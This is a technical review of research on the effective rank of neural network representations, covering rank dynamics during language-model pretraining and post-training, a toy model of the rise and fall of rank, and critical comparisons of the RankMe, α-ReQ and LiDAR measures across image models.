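| *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* | Language models | Input token vectors, intrinsic dimension | Early approach to a low value, then stable |

The evidence that rank inside the network rises and later declines looks fairly solid for models of this kind. The initial drop has less support, partly because it is visible only in checkpoints from the first few hundred or thousand steps.

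### Abilities that improve while rank falls

Language models are usually judged by the answers they give, not by a linear probe on their vectors. Li and colleagues compared the rank curves of five Pythia models, from 1B to 12B parameters, with three measures based on the models' answers.

Li and colleagues measured how closely language models agree with n-gram statistics. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of short token sequences in the training text. Their variant uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the probabilities that this variant and the language model gave to answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The matching run was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases and at most five in 89%, so high agreement mostly means that the language model has learned the statistics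 of short phrases.

The other two were accuracy on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For both, the models answered without seeing worked examples.

| Phase | Rank | Agreement with n-gram statistics | SciQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Rises | Rises and peaks near the end | Improves | Smaller part of the gain |
| Contraction | Falls | Levels off or declines slightly | Improves | Most of the gain |

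Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and learn to use longer contexts during contraction. The first claim follows fairly directly from the n-gram curve. The second is more of a guess, because TriviaQA questions can be hard for reasons other than context length. The answers are often names, and a model may need to see a rare name many times before it can produce it. Accuracy on TriviaQA could therefore rise late in training even if the model's use of context had stopped improving.

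Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with rank, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.89 in the five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. The choice of checkpoints included in the calculation may explain why these correlations are so clearly negative even though SciQ accuracy also improved during the expansion, when rank was rising.

Suppose accuracy improves at each of ten checkpoints, while rank climbs to a peak at the third and then falls. Numbered from lowest (1) to highest (10), the rank values might run 6, 8, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Their Spearman correlation with accuracy is then −0.84. Reversing the list moves the peak to the eighth checkpoint and changes the correlation to +0.84. The model improves throughout in both cases, so the sign only reflects how many checkpoints fall on each side of the peak.

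In a separate fine-tuning experiment on OLMo-2 1B checkpoints, Li and colleagues report that more pretraining was associated with higher rank. This can be consistent with the negative SciQ correlation if the two results cover different stretches of training. But even for this one model, it isn't safe to say that rank falls as the model improves later in training.

The p-values for the correlations are as low as 3 in a billion, but their calculation treats checkpoints as independent observations, and checkpoints from one run are far from independent. During the contraction, the learning rate also falls, the model sees more text, and its weights have more time to settle. Any of these could lower rank, raise accuracy or do both. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

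The Pythia models kept improving long after their rank had peaked. This evidence is correlational, but it is enough to refute the claim that higher rank always means a better model. The checkpoints don't show whether the contraction caused any of the improvement, or whether preventing it would have made the models worse. The contraction also doesn't mean that the weaker directions had become useless, because SciQ accuracy dropped steeply when Li and colleagues kept only the leading ones. Evidence from more model families would help show how general the pattern is, but only experiments that change rank can settle the causal question.

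### Small models that get worse as rank falls

In some small language models, rank falls late in pretraining as performance gets worse. Researchers call this decline in performance saturation, and it occurs in Pythia models with up to about 160 million parameters. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) connects it to the softmax bottleneck. A language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying its last vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. If the vector has $d$ coordinates, the scores can vary in at most $d$ independent ways, however many tokens there are.

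Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether low rank causes saturation. They mostly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which is made of weights, so their results don't automatically apply to the rank of the vectors a model produces. In Pythia-14M, the matrix's rank dropped sharply near the end of training, just as the loss got worse. They then trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except for a change in how its attention layers connect to the rest of the network, and saw neither the drop in rank nor the worsening loss.

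Another version of this model, trained on 8 billion tokens in small batches, declined gradually to a much lower rank, yet its loss didn't get worse. Low rank in this matrix therefore wasn't enough to produce saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that how suddenly rank drops may matter more than its final value, and that Pythia's attention design may have contributed to both the drop and the damage.

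In their wider set of 108 models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the token matrices, larger batches and stronger weight decay both gave the unembedding matrix a higher rank. But loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size, and the weight decay that minimized it depended on the size of the model. Models with lower loss tended to have higher rank, with many exceptions. For instance, models of one size with nearly the same loss had ranks from about 40% to 80% of the maximum.

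When the learning rate fell only to 10% of its peak, instead of to 1% or zero, rank ended somewhat higher and loss was worse. Pythia and OLMo-2 both lower the learning rate during training, so the learning-rate schedule could cause part of the late fall in rank in these larger models. Continuing a run from the rank peak at a constant learning rate would test whether rank still falls.

At first sight these results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, but the two papers mostly ask different questions. Kulkarni and colleagues compare finished models that trained in different ways, and their models are much smaller. When they did look at last-token vectors, as Li and colleagues do, they found that rank varied little from model to model and didn't explain differences in performance. That is compatible with rank changing a lot within one run. (Their one-line summary of Li and colleagues has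 the finding backwards. It associates low rank with n-gram memorisation and high rank with long-range dependencies.)

The SciQ correlations cover only models with at least a billion parameters. We don't know whether a late fall in rank would go with better answers in the smallest Pythia models, and the saturation results are a reason to doubt that it would.

### A toy model of the expansion and contraction

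Li and colleagues also propose an explanation for why rank rises and then falls with no change in the loss function. They simplify the language model to a linear classifier in which each class stands for a possible next token. A matrix $\theta$ maps each input $s$ to a feature vector $f(s)$ with $d$ coordinates. Each class $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$, and its score is the dot product $f(s)\cdot w_j$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\alpha_j(s)$, and the loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability.

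They also assume that all inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, so that learning about one input doesn't affect the features of another. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives, for an input whose correct class is $c$,

$$\frac{df(s)}{dt} = \eta\Big(w_c - \sum_j \alpha_j(s)\,w_j\Big)$$

The features move towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the average of all weight vectors, where each class counts according to its predicted probability. The movement stops once the prediction is right and confident. The weight vectors follow a matching rule:

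$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = \eta\sum_s \big(\mathbf{1}[c_s=j]-\alpha_j(s)\big)\,f(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[c_s=j]$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct class for input $s$ and 0 otherwise. Each training example pulls its class towards that example's input, so a class with ten examples gets ten times as many pulls as a class with one. The model therefore learns frequent classes first.

If the features and weights start out balanced (formally, if $f^\top f = WW^\top$, where the rows of $f$ are the feature vectors and the columns of $W$ are the weight vectors), they stay balanced and share the same directions and singular values. Each singular value then follows

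$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\,h_i\,\sigma_i$$

where $h_i$ measures how much of the remaining prediction error lies along direction $i$. Growth is proportional to size, so directions that are already large gain more in absolute terms.

In the simulation, the features and weights of frequent classes separated first, and their directions aligned. Both sets of vectors then expanded as the predictions for frequent classes became more confident, and effective rank rose. The rare classes began to separate next. Because there were fewer dimensions than classes, no unused directions remained, so the model encoded the rare classes along directions it was already using, mostly the dominant one. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value was growing faster than the second largest, and effective rank fell.

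Li and colleagues attribute the contraction partly to proportional growth, which can't lower effective rank on its own. For example, if features with mean zero have singular values of 3 and 2, their covariance effective rank is about 1.85. If both values double, the rank stays the same because it depends only on their ratio. If the larger one doubles while the smaller one grows by half, they become 6 and 3, and the rank falls to about 1.65. So the contraction requires $h_i$ to be larger for the dominant direction, which means that the errors still left to fix must lie mostly along it. This was evidently the case in the simulation, but the growth equation doesn't guarantee it.

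Control runs suggest that rare classes and limited dimensions contribute to the contraction. Rank kept rising after the initial phase when every class had the same number of examples, and also when there were three dimensions and four classes. Three dimensions are enough to separate four classes freely because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the contraction. Rank rose and quickly levelled off, and when the classes were unequal in size, the model learned only the most common ones.

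Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. There is also some evidence that the vectors of common tokens become more stable than those of rare ones. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the input vectors of individual tokens across checkpoints of Pythia and SmolLM2. The vectors of more frequent tokens tended to move less around their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5. The relationship was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words. The paper started measuring only after the early part of training, on the assumption that frequent tokens stabilise first, so its results don't test the order in which a model learns tokens.

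Each input to the toy model is a separate unit vector with no context, so the model can't explain why contraction would go with better use of long contexts. If anything, it suggests that rare tokens become distinguishable late in training, which fits the alternative explanation of the TriviaQA results. It describes one rise and one fall, so it doesn't account for the repeated cycles in OLMo-2 7B. It also doesn't carry over to I-JEPA, which has no classes and uses a squared-error loss, one of the changes that made the toy model's contraction disappear.

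Researchers could test the toy model on small transformers. If the model is right, the contraction should weaken when token frequencies in the training text are more even, or when the vocabulary shrinks towards the number of dimensions. A contraction that persisted under both changes would need another explanation.

### Rank after pretraining

Li and colleagues also followed rank through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They used Tülu 3.1, which is built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training (a method called DPO) then makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Last, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem. Rank rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily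 during the third.

They compare DPO to contrastive methods like SimCLR because DPO's loss can be written as a contrastive loss with one negative example. But SimCLR pushes vectors apart directly, whereas DPO pushes apart the probabilities of two responses. A model could change those probabilities without spreading out its internal vectors, so the shared formula doesn't by itself explain the rise in rank.

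Li and colleagues also tested how the model's problem-solving changed as rank fell during reinforcement learning. They used AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more problems than it had before reinforcement learning when $k = 16$, but fewer when $k = 256$.

This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on some problems and stops solving others. Suppose that before reinforcement learning it solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and that afterwards the rates are 90% and zero. With 16 attempts per problem, the expected share of problems solved at least once rises slightly, from 48% to 50%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 96% to 50%, because the model no longer solves the harder problem, which it usually solved at least once before.

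Li and colleagues suggest that higher rank helps a model explore different solutions. Lower rank and less varied answers appeared together here, but only in one model and one sequence of stages, and reinforcement learning changes a model in many other ways. The vectors used to compute rank also come from single passages of text, while the variety of answers depends on random sampling from the model's output probabilities. Those probabilities can become more concentrated on one answer without any change in effective rank, for example if all the last-layer vectors get longer by the same factor.

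## The case for rank: RankMe

The language-model checkpoints suggest that rank can fall while a model improves. Much of the case for high rank as a sign of good features comes from image models, specifically from the 2023 paper in which Garrido and colleagues introduced RankMe. Until then, researchers had tuned joint-embedding methods by training many models and keeping the one with the best probe accuracy, which requires labels. Garrido and colleagues wanted to choose without labels. They argued mathematically that good features need high rank, then tested this on 110 models.

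### Why a linear probe needs rank

A linear probe turns a matrix of embeddings $\mathbf{Z}$ into predictions $\mathbf{P}=\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{W}+\mathbf{1}b^\top$, where $\mathbf{W}$ holds the weights and $b$ is a bias added to every row. Multiplying by $\mathbf{W}$ can't create new directions, and the bias adds at most one, so

$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P}) \le \operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{Z}) + 1$$

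The probe tries to match a target matrix $\mathbf{Y}$ with one row per image and one column per class. Each row has a 1 in the column of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. By the Eckart–Young theorem, predictions of rank $R$ have a squared error of at least

$$\lVert \mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{P}\rVert_F^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{r=R+1}^{C}\sigma_r^2(\mathbf{Y})$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\sigma_r(\mathbf{Y})$ is the $r$-th largest singular value of the targets.

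Suppose there are four classes with 25 images each. The target matrix then has four singular values of 5, so each missing direction costs at least 25 units of squared error out of a total of 100. Predictions of rank 1 have an error of at least 75, and predictions of rank 3 have an error of at least 25. At rank 4 the bound is zero. The target matrix has only four directions to match, so a fifth can't lower the bound any further. This is why Garrido and colleagues say that the benefit of rank levels off once it exceeds the number of classes. (Because the bias supplies one direction, embeddings of rank 3 are already enough here.)

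RankMe makes a similar argument for classification using Cover's theorem, which gives the probability that a flat boundary can separate randomly labelled points. This probability rises with the number of dimensions. For 20 points in general position with random yes-or-no labels and a boundary through the origin, it is about 1% in 5 dimensions, 50% in 10 and 99% in 15.

But Cover's theorem is of little use for a dataset the size of ImageNet. The probability that randomly labeled points are linearly separable falls below one half once there are more than twice as many points as dimensions. With a million images and at most 2,048 dimensions, it is practically zero at any rank. Probes succeed on real images because the labels aren't random.

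The Eckart–Young bound also concerns squared error, not top-1 accuracy. Suppose an encoder placed every image of class $c$ at position $c$ on a line. A probe that gives class $c$ the score $2cz-c^2$ at position $z$ would classify every image correctly, even with 1,000 classes. At $z=3$, for example, class 3 scores 9 and classes 2 and 4 score 8. In practice, small variations between images would make the probe confuse neighbouring classes, and extra directions let the classes sit further apart. Higher rank therefore plausibly helps, usually, but the theorem doesn't set a minimum rank for accurate classification.

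### Algebraic rank and effective rank

The theorem uses the ordinary rank, not the effective rank. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) points out that most embedding matrices have full rank in this sense. If the embeddings have 2,048 dimensions and the task has 1,000 classes, the lower bound on the error is then zero for nearly every model, so it can't explain why some models do better than others.

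Garrido and colleagues connect the theorem to RankMe by treating RankMe as a smooth measure of rank. Across their models, its correlation with the number of singular values above a small threshold was 0.99. However, directions with singular values below that threshold still count in the theorem, and a probe without a penalty on large weights can use them.

Tsitsulin and colleagues derive the best possible squared error exactly. Leaving out the bias, write the embeddings as $\mathbf{Z}=\mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$, where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ contains the nonzero singular values and the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are the corresponding patterns across images. Then

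$$\min_{\mathbf{W}}\lVert\mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{W}\rVert_F^2 = \lVert\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F^2 - \lVert\mathbf{U}^\top\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F^2$$

The singular values cancel out, so the fit depends only on how much of the labels lies within the span of $\mathbf{U}$. RankMe depends only on the singular values, so it can change a lot while the algebraic rank and the best fit stay the same. This happens, for example, when a network increases a small but nonzero singular value.

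The formula also shows that high rank is not enough if the embeddings are unrelated to the labels. If an encoder gave each of a million images a random vector of 2,048 numbers, the embeddings would have full rank but would capture only about 0.2% of the target matrix's squared size on average. In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) describe a thought experiment in which a good set of representations is shuffled among the images. The spectrum would stay the same, and so would RankMe, but the representations would no longer match the labels.

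Evenly sized singular values still matter in practice because most people train probes by gradient descent for a limited time, and weak directions take longer to fit. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the spectrum follows a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the time needed to fit $N$ training examples grows at most in proportion to $N^\alpha$. With 10,000 examples, going from $\alpha=1$ to $\alpha=1.5$ multiplies this upper bound by 100. Garrido and colleagues similarly argue that a more even spectrum makes probes easier to train. These arguments support using effective rank more directly than the Eckart–Young theorem does, but they concern how quickly a probe learns rather than what the vectors contain.

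### From training fit to later tasks

Even if higher rank did guarantee a better fit, it would only be a fit to the training images, using embeddings that users normally discard. To reach the accuracy people care about, Garrido and colleagues need three further assumptions:

- **Probes don't overfit:** a better fit on the training images goes with better accuracy on unseen images.
- **Embeddings and representations improve together:** a model with better embeddings also has better representations.
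- **Rank carries over to new datasets:** a model with higher rank on the pretraining images also has higher rank on other images.

RankMe tested these assumptions with SimCLR, VICReg, DINO and two variants of VICReg. All the models used a ResNet-50 encoder, and the main runs lasted 100 epochs on ImageNet. The tests covered 11 datasets, including satellite images, scenes and car models. The study was large for its time, but it didn't include vision transformers or masked-prediction methods such as I-JEPA.

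Training and test accuracy were highly correlated, which supports the first assumption. The third assumption was also well supported, since rank on ImageNet correlated with rank on other datasets at above 0.99. The relationship was less clear for Stanford Cars, whose images overlap little with ImageNet.

The link between embeddings and representations is weaker. Garrido and colleagues describe it as almost monotonic, but their SimCLR runs contain large exceptions. These seven runs differ only in temperature, and both accuracies are for ImageNet.

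| Temperature | RankMe of embeddings | Embedding accuracy | Representation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 123 | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| 0.07 | 197 | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.1 | 314 | 56.5% | 67.1% |
| 0.15 | 299 | 56.9% | 68.5% |
| 0.2 | 221 | 54.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 49.2% | 67.5% |
| 0.4 | 72 | 44.7% | 66.4% |

RankMe has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the accuracy of the embeddings, but only 0.57 with that of the representations. The runs at temperatures 0.05 and 0.3 have nearly the same rank, yet the accuracy of their representations differs by 8 points. So even when only one setting changes within one method, rank can predict accuracy much better for the embeddings, which users discard, than for the representations they keep.

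DINO's embeddings can be far less accurate than its representations. In the run with the lowest rank, 11, the embeddings reached 2.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while the representations reached 64.1%. Low rank clearly damaged the embeddings, but the representations were only about 8 points below those of the best DINO run, which had a rank of 524 and reached 72.4%.

### High rank without the best features

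Across most of the runs, higher rank went with better representations when Garrido and colleagues compared models trained with the same method. The trend was clearest for DINO. They saw similar behaviour when they replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network or a nearest-neighbour classifier. (One of the 11 datasets, Food101, adds no evidence. Every model scored about 75.0% on it, including the DINO run with 2.6% on ImageNet, which looks like an evaluation error.)

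The most striking exceptions come from VICReg. These runs used an agreement weight of 25, a covariance weight of 4 and a learning rate of 0.3 unless the table gives a different value.

| VICReg setting | RankMe of embeddings | ImageNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance weight 0.3 | 102 | 63.9% | 52.6% |
| Covariance weight 1 | 1,088 | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Covariance weight 4 | 1,809 | 68.2% | 55.7% |
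| Covariance weight 16 | 1,938 | 67.8% | 51.1% |
| Agreement weight 5 | 1,938 | 64.1% | 42.6% |
| Learning rate 0.4 | 1,422 | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The run with an agreement weight of 5 has an embedding rank close to the maximum of 2,048, but its representations perform about as well on ImageNet as those of a run with a rank of 102. Garrido and colleagues call such full-rank solutions degenerate. With so little weight on agreement, the loss mostly rewards spreading the embeddings out, regardless of what the directions encode.

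The first three rows roughly fit the predicted levelling-off. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and accuracy rises by 3.4 points as rank goes from 102 to 1,088, then by only 0.8 as it reaches 1,809. But on Stanford Cars, accuracy falls by almost 8 points as the covariance weight goes from 1 to 16. A limit set by the number of classes could explain a plateau but not this drop. Some features useful for telling cars apart seem to have become weaker or harder to read as the overall rank went up.

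Garrido and colleagues conclude that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Their results support "necessary" only in the sense that a given method needs high rank to perform its best, since models with much lower rank still had useful representations. They also say that researchers should use RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, because other factors also affect performance. For example, the best SimCLR run reached 68.5% with a rank of 299, and the best VICReg run reached 68.6% with a rank almost five times as high.

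The choice of experiments probably makes the overall relationship look stronger. Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly affect rank, such as loss weights and temperatures, and some of these settings caused severe collapse. A measure of collapse should identify such models well, but choosing the best of several healthy models is harder. Arputharaj and colleagues later made a similar criticism of earlier studies, which had tested one measure at a time on a narrow range of models.

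### Choosing a setting by rank

The main practical use of RankMe is choosing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. The researcher trains one model per candidate value and keeps the one with the highest RankMe. If several neighbouring values share the highest rank, the researcher picks the one where rank first reaches its maximum.

Garrido and colleagues compared this rule with α-ReQ and with an oracle, which uses labels to pick the model with the best ImageNet accuracy. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of the chosen models, in percent.

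| Setting varied | Embeddings: oracle | RankMe | α-ReQ | Representations: oracle | RankMe | α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg covariance weight | 59.7 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| VICReg agreement weight | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| VICReg learning rate | 59.7 | 59.7 | 36.2 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 59.5 |
| VICReg weight decay | 59.7 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
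| SimCLR temperature | 56.9 | 56.5 | 51.5 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| SimCLR learning rate | 56.9 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR weight decay | 57.1 | 57.1 | 49.0 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
| DINO teacher temperature | 54.6 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| DINO student temperature | 64.8 | 64.8 | 53.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 66.2 |

RankMe's choices score on average less than half a point below the oracle's, for both embeddings and representations. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels and takes a few minutes to compute.

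Still, a small gap doesn't always mean a good choice. Choosing SimCLR's temperature by RankMe gives 0.1, which produces the second-best embeddings of the seven runs but only the fourth-best representations. On the datasets other than ImageNet, this choice averages 1.7 points above the oracle's with embeddings and about one point below it with representations.

The rule also depends on when two ranks count as equal, and Garrido and colleagues don't give a tolerance. For VICReg's agreement weight, the four values from 5 to 20 all produce ranks between 1,938 and 1,945. A weight of 10 produces the highest rank and 66.7% accuracy, but the plateau rule picks 20, which reaches 67.9%. For SimCLR's learning rate, treating ranks of 293 and 299 as equal lowers accuracy instead. The published choice reaches 68.0%, while the run with the highest rank, which the oracle also picks, reaches 68.5%.

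They repeated the test with models pretrained on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal photographs in 8,142 classes. For VICReg's covariance weight, RankMe's choice reached 36.9% on that dataset, compared with 37.0% for an oracle using iNaturalist labels and 35.6% for one using ImageNet labels. For SimCLR's temperature, RankMe's choice was about 1.5 points below either oracle.

The results were more mixed after fine-tuning. With labels for 1% of ImageNet, the SimCLR model whose temperature was selected with RankMe reached 30.9% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for the best available model. But selecting by linear-probe accuracy on all of ImageNet gave only 31.3%, so much of this gap seems to come from the difference between probing and fine-tuning. For object detection, the VICReg model whose covariance weight was selected with RankMe matched the best available model.

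### How strong the comparison with α-ReQ is

RankMe did better than α-ReQ in most of these tests, and its worst failures were much less severe. The largest gap on embeddings came from tuning VICReg's learning rate, where selecting by α-ReQ gave a model with 36.2% accuracy and selecting by RankMe gave one with 59.7%. The model selected by α-ReQ had a RankMe of only 101, so it was easily ruled out under RankMe. A power law describes such collapsed embeddings poorly, which makes the fitted exponent unreliable.

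Agrawal and colleagues designed α-ReQ for representations, so the right half of the table is a fairer test. There, α-ReQ picks a different learning rate but still scores almost 9 points below RankMe. Garrido and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the exponent and accuracy on representations, and no tendency for accuracy to improve as the exponent approached 1.

The even larger gap for SimCLR's weight decay is misleading. RankMe was about 300 for all six values, so it gave no basis for choosing among them, and the plateau rule took the smallest. α-ReQ took the largest, which scored only 32.3% on ImageNet. But the two models scored 38.9% and 38.7% on iNaturalist, and both scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10. The low ImageNet score is probably due to a problem with that probe rather than a bad encoder.

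The comparison also doesn't test α-ReQ as its inventors proposed using it. They proposed training probes on labelled data for some of the models to find a good range for the exponent, then using that range to narrow down the rest. Garrido and colleagues compared α-ReQ and RankMe as label-free methods, where RankMe has the advantage that a higher value is always supposed to be better.

The original evidence for α-ReQ also differs in kind. Agrawal and colleagues found correlations of about 0.92 in magnitude between the exponent and accuracy on STL-10, but they compared layers at different depths in several networks. Deeper layers had exponents closer to 1 and higher accuracy, so depth could account for much of the correlation. They also found a strong relationship when they varied the settings of Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which is closer to what Garrido and colleagues tested.

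### Finished models and checkpoints

All of these experiments compare finished models. RankMe needs relatively few images, which Garrido and colleagues call encouraging for its use during training, but they didn't test whether it identifies the best checkpoint within a run.

Choosing a checkpoint within a run differs from choosing training settings because low rank can have different causes. In the experiments above, the models with the lowest ranks mostly had settings that allowed the embeddings to collapse, such as a small covariance weight. Within one run, the settings stay the same, and rank may fall because the network is discarding nuisance variation. In Thilak and colleagues' runs, choosing the highest-rank checkpoint worked badly for I-JEPA but well for DINO.

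## Rank compared with accuracy across many models

The first systematic challenge to RankMe was the 2024 paper in which Thilak and colleagues proposed LiDAR. That paper is the source of the I-JEPA runs in which RankMe picked poor checkpoints. They argued that effective rank counts every direction in which the vectors vary, useful or not, and that researchers can use the training task to identify which directions to discount. Other researchers have since compared rank with accuracy in hundreds of published image models and in speech models. In these comparisons, the correlation between rank and accuracy depends heavily on which models are included.

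### How LiDAR discounts variation between views

LiDAR builds on linear discriminant analysis, a classification method that finds directions in which classes differ a lot relative to the spread within each class. Because there are no labels, LiDAR treats each input as a separate class and its views as the members of that class.

Let $e(\tilde x)$ be the embedding of a view $\tilde x$ of input $x$, $\mu_x$ the average over the views of $x$, and $\mu$ the average over all inputs. One covariance matrix describes how inputs differ from each other, and another describes how views of one input differ:

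$$\Sigma_b = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mu_x-\mu)(\mu_x-\mu)^\top\big], \qquad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[(e(\tilde x)-\mu_x)(e(\tilde x)-\mu_x)^\top\big] + \delta I$$

The small constant $\delta$ makes sure that $\Sigma_w$ has an inverse. LiDAR is the effective rank formula applied to the eigenvalues of a combined matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

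If both matrices are diagonal, each eigenvalue is one direction's variance between inputs divided by its variance between views. Suppose embeddings vary along four directions. In two, the variance is 1 between inputs and 0.1 between views, and in the other two these values are swapped. The total variance is 1.1 in every direction, so the covariance effective rank is 4. The ratios are 10, 10, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a LiDAR of about 2.1.

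Because LiDAR divides by the variance between views, it can fall when the features have, if anything, improved. With only the first two directions, both ratios are 10 and LiDAR is 2. If the network becomes better at ignoring the choice of view along one direction, so that the variance between views drops from 0.1 to 0.001, that direction's ratio rises to 1,000 and LiDAR falls to about 1.06. A larger $\delta$ limits this effect but also makes LiDAR worse at ignoring noise.

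LiDAR also takes more computation than RankMe, because it needs many views of each image and a matrix inverse. For I-JEPA, Thilak and colleagues used 1,000 images with 50 masked versions of each. For VICReg, whose vectors are longer, they used 10,000 images with 10 views each.

### LiDAR and RankMe as predictors of probe accuracy

Thilak and colleagues compared both measures with ImageNet probe accuracy for five training methods. They also computed RankMe on augmented images (masked images for I-JEPA and data2vec) to see how much of LiDAR's advantage comes from using the same inputs as in training. The table gives Kendall's τ.

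| Method | What they compared | RankMe | RankMe, augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | Checkpoints from all runs | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | Checkpoints from all runs | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| DINO | Checkpoints from all runs | 0.63 | – | 0.72 |
| SimCLR | 30 finished models | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 32 finished models | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR does better than RankMe in every row. For I-JEPA, about 70% of LiDAR's advantage disappears when RankMe uses masked images and the student vectors used in the loss. For SimCLR, data2vec and VICReg, using augmented images for RankMe closes less than a third of the gap, so LiDAR's improvement on these methods seems to come mostly from discounting variation between views.

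The first three rows favor any measure that rises steadily, because accuracy mostly improves during a run and even the epoch number would correlate with it. In I-JEPA, LiDAR climbs steadily while RankMe rises and falls, which gives LiDAR an advantage whether or not it captures feature quality. Every model in the SimCLR and VICReg rows trained for 100 epochs, so steady growth during training can't explain LiDAR's lead of 0.32 in SimCLR and 0.60 in VICReg.

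Across the 32 VICReg settings, RankMe's Spearman correlation with accuracy fell from 0.61 at epoch 20 to 0.41 at epoch 60 and 0.32 at epoch 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.70 to 0.88 to 0.92. Thilak and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the settings differ early on mainly in how far each model has escaped collapse, which rank measures well, and later differ more in what the embedding directions encode.

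These VICReg figures come from representations, whereas Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe for embeddings, so they don't test RankMe as intended. LiDAR is just as sensitive to the choice of layer. Its results were much worse on VICReg's embeddings, where in some cases it correlated negatively with accuracy. For I-JEPA, the results also depend on whether the vectors come from the student or the teacher. In the runs that varied the size of the hidden blocks, LiDAR's τ was 0.79 with the student's vectors but 0.29 with the teacher's, the same as plain RankMe. LiDAR also failed in a later test on LeJEPA models.

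### High correlation, wrong model

Thilak and colleagues thought it was somewhat contrived to vary one setting at a time, because experts have usually tuned the others already. So they also trained I-JEPA with 20 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and masking. In this test, RankMe on masked images had the highest correlation with accuracy, with a τ of 0.90 using the student's vectors. Plain RankMe had a τ of 0.83, and LiDAR had 0.84 or 0.86, depending on whether the vectors came from the student or the teacher.

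But when each measure picked a single checkpoint, the order was reversed:

| Chosen by | ImageNet | Average of five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best ImageNet accuracy | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| RankMe (all versions) | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| LiDAR, student's vectors | 61.2% | 76.2% |
| LiDAR, teacher's vectors | 66.9% | 77.3% |

A τ of 0.90 is compatible with a loss of more than 15 points because τ counts all pairs of checkpoints equally, while selection depends only on which checkpoint scores highest. If a measure puts 100 checkpoints in perfect order, except that it gives the 30th best the highest score, only 29 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order. τ is then 0.99, but selecting the top scorer gives the 30th best checkpoint. The random settings produced accuracies from close to zero to about 70%, so most pairs were easy to order.

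The last column shows that the best checkpoint depends on the task. RankMe's choice reached 66.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.7% for the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy, but it was almost 10 points behind that checkpoint on Food-101. A measure that uses no labels can't identify the better checkpoint for both tasks.

### 260 published image models

Choosing among other people's finished models is harder still, because they differ in architecture, training data and method. Arputharaj and colleagues tested seven measures that use a model's representation but no labels, on 260 published image models and six datasets. They measured accuracy with a regularised least-squares probe and, as a check, with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image.

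Only 32 of the models count as self-supervised, while 209 learned from labels and 19 did both. The study therefore mostly tests whether rank predicts quality in supervised networks, a claim Garrido and colleagues did not make. The table gives RankMe's Spearman correlation with probe accuracy, with statistically insignificant values in parentheses.

| Dataset | All 260 | ConvNeXT (52) | RegNet (63) | ResNet (64) | Vision transformer (55) |
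|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
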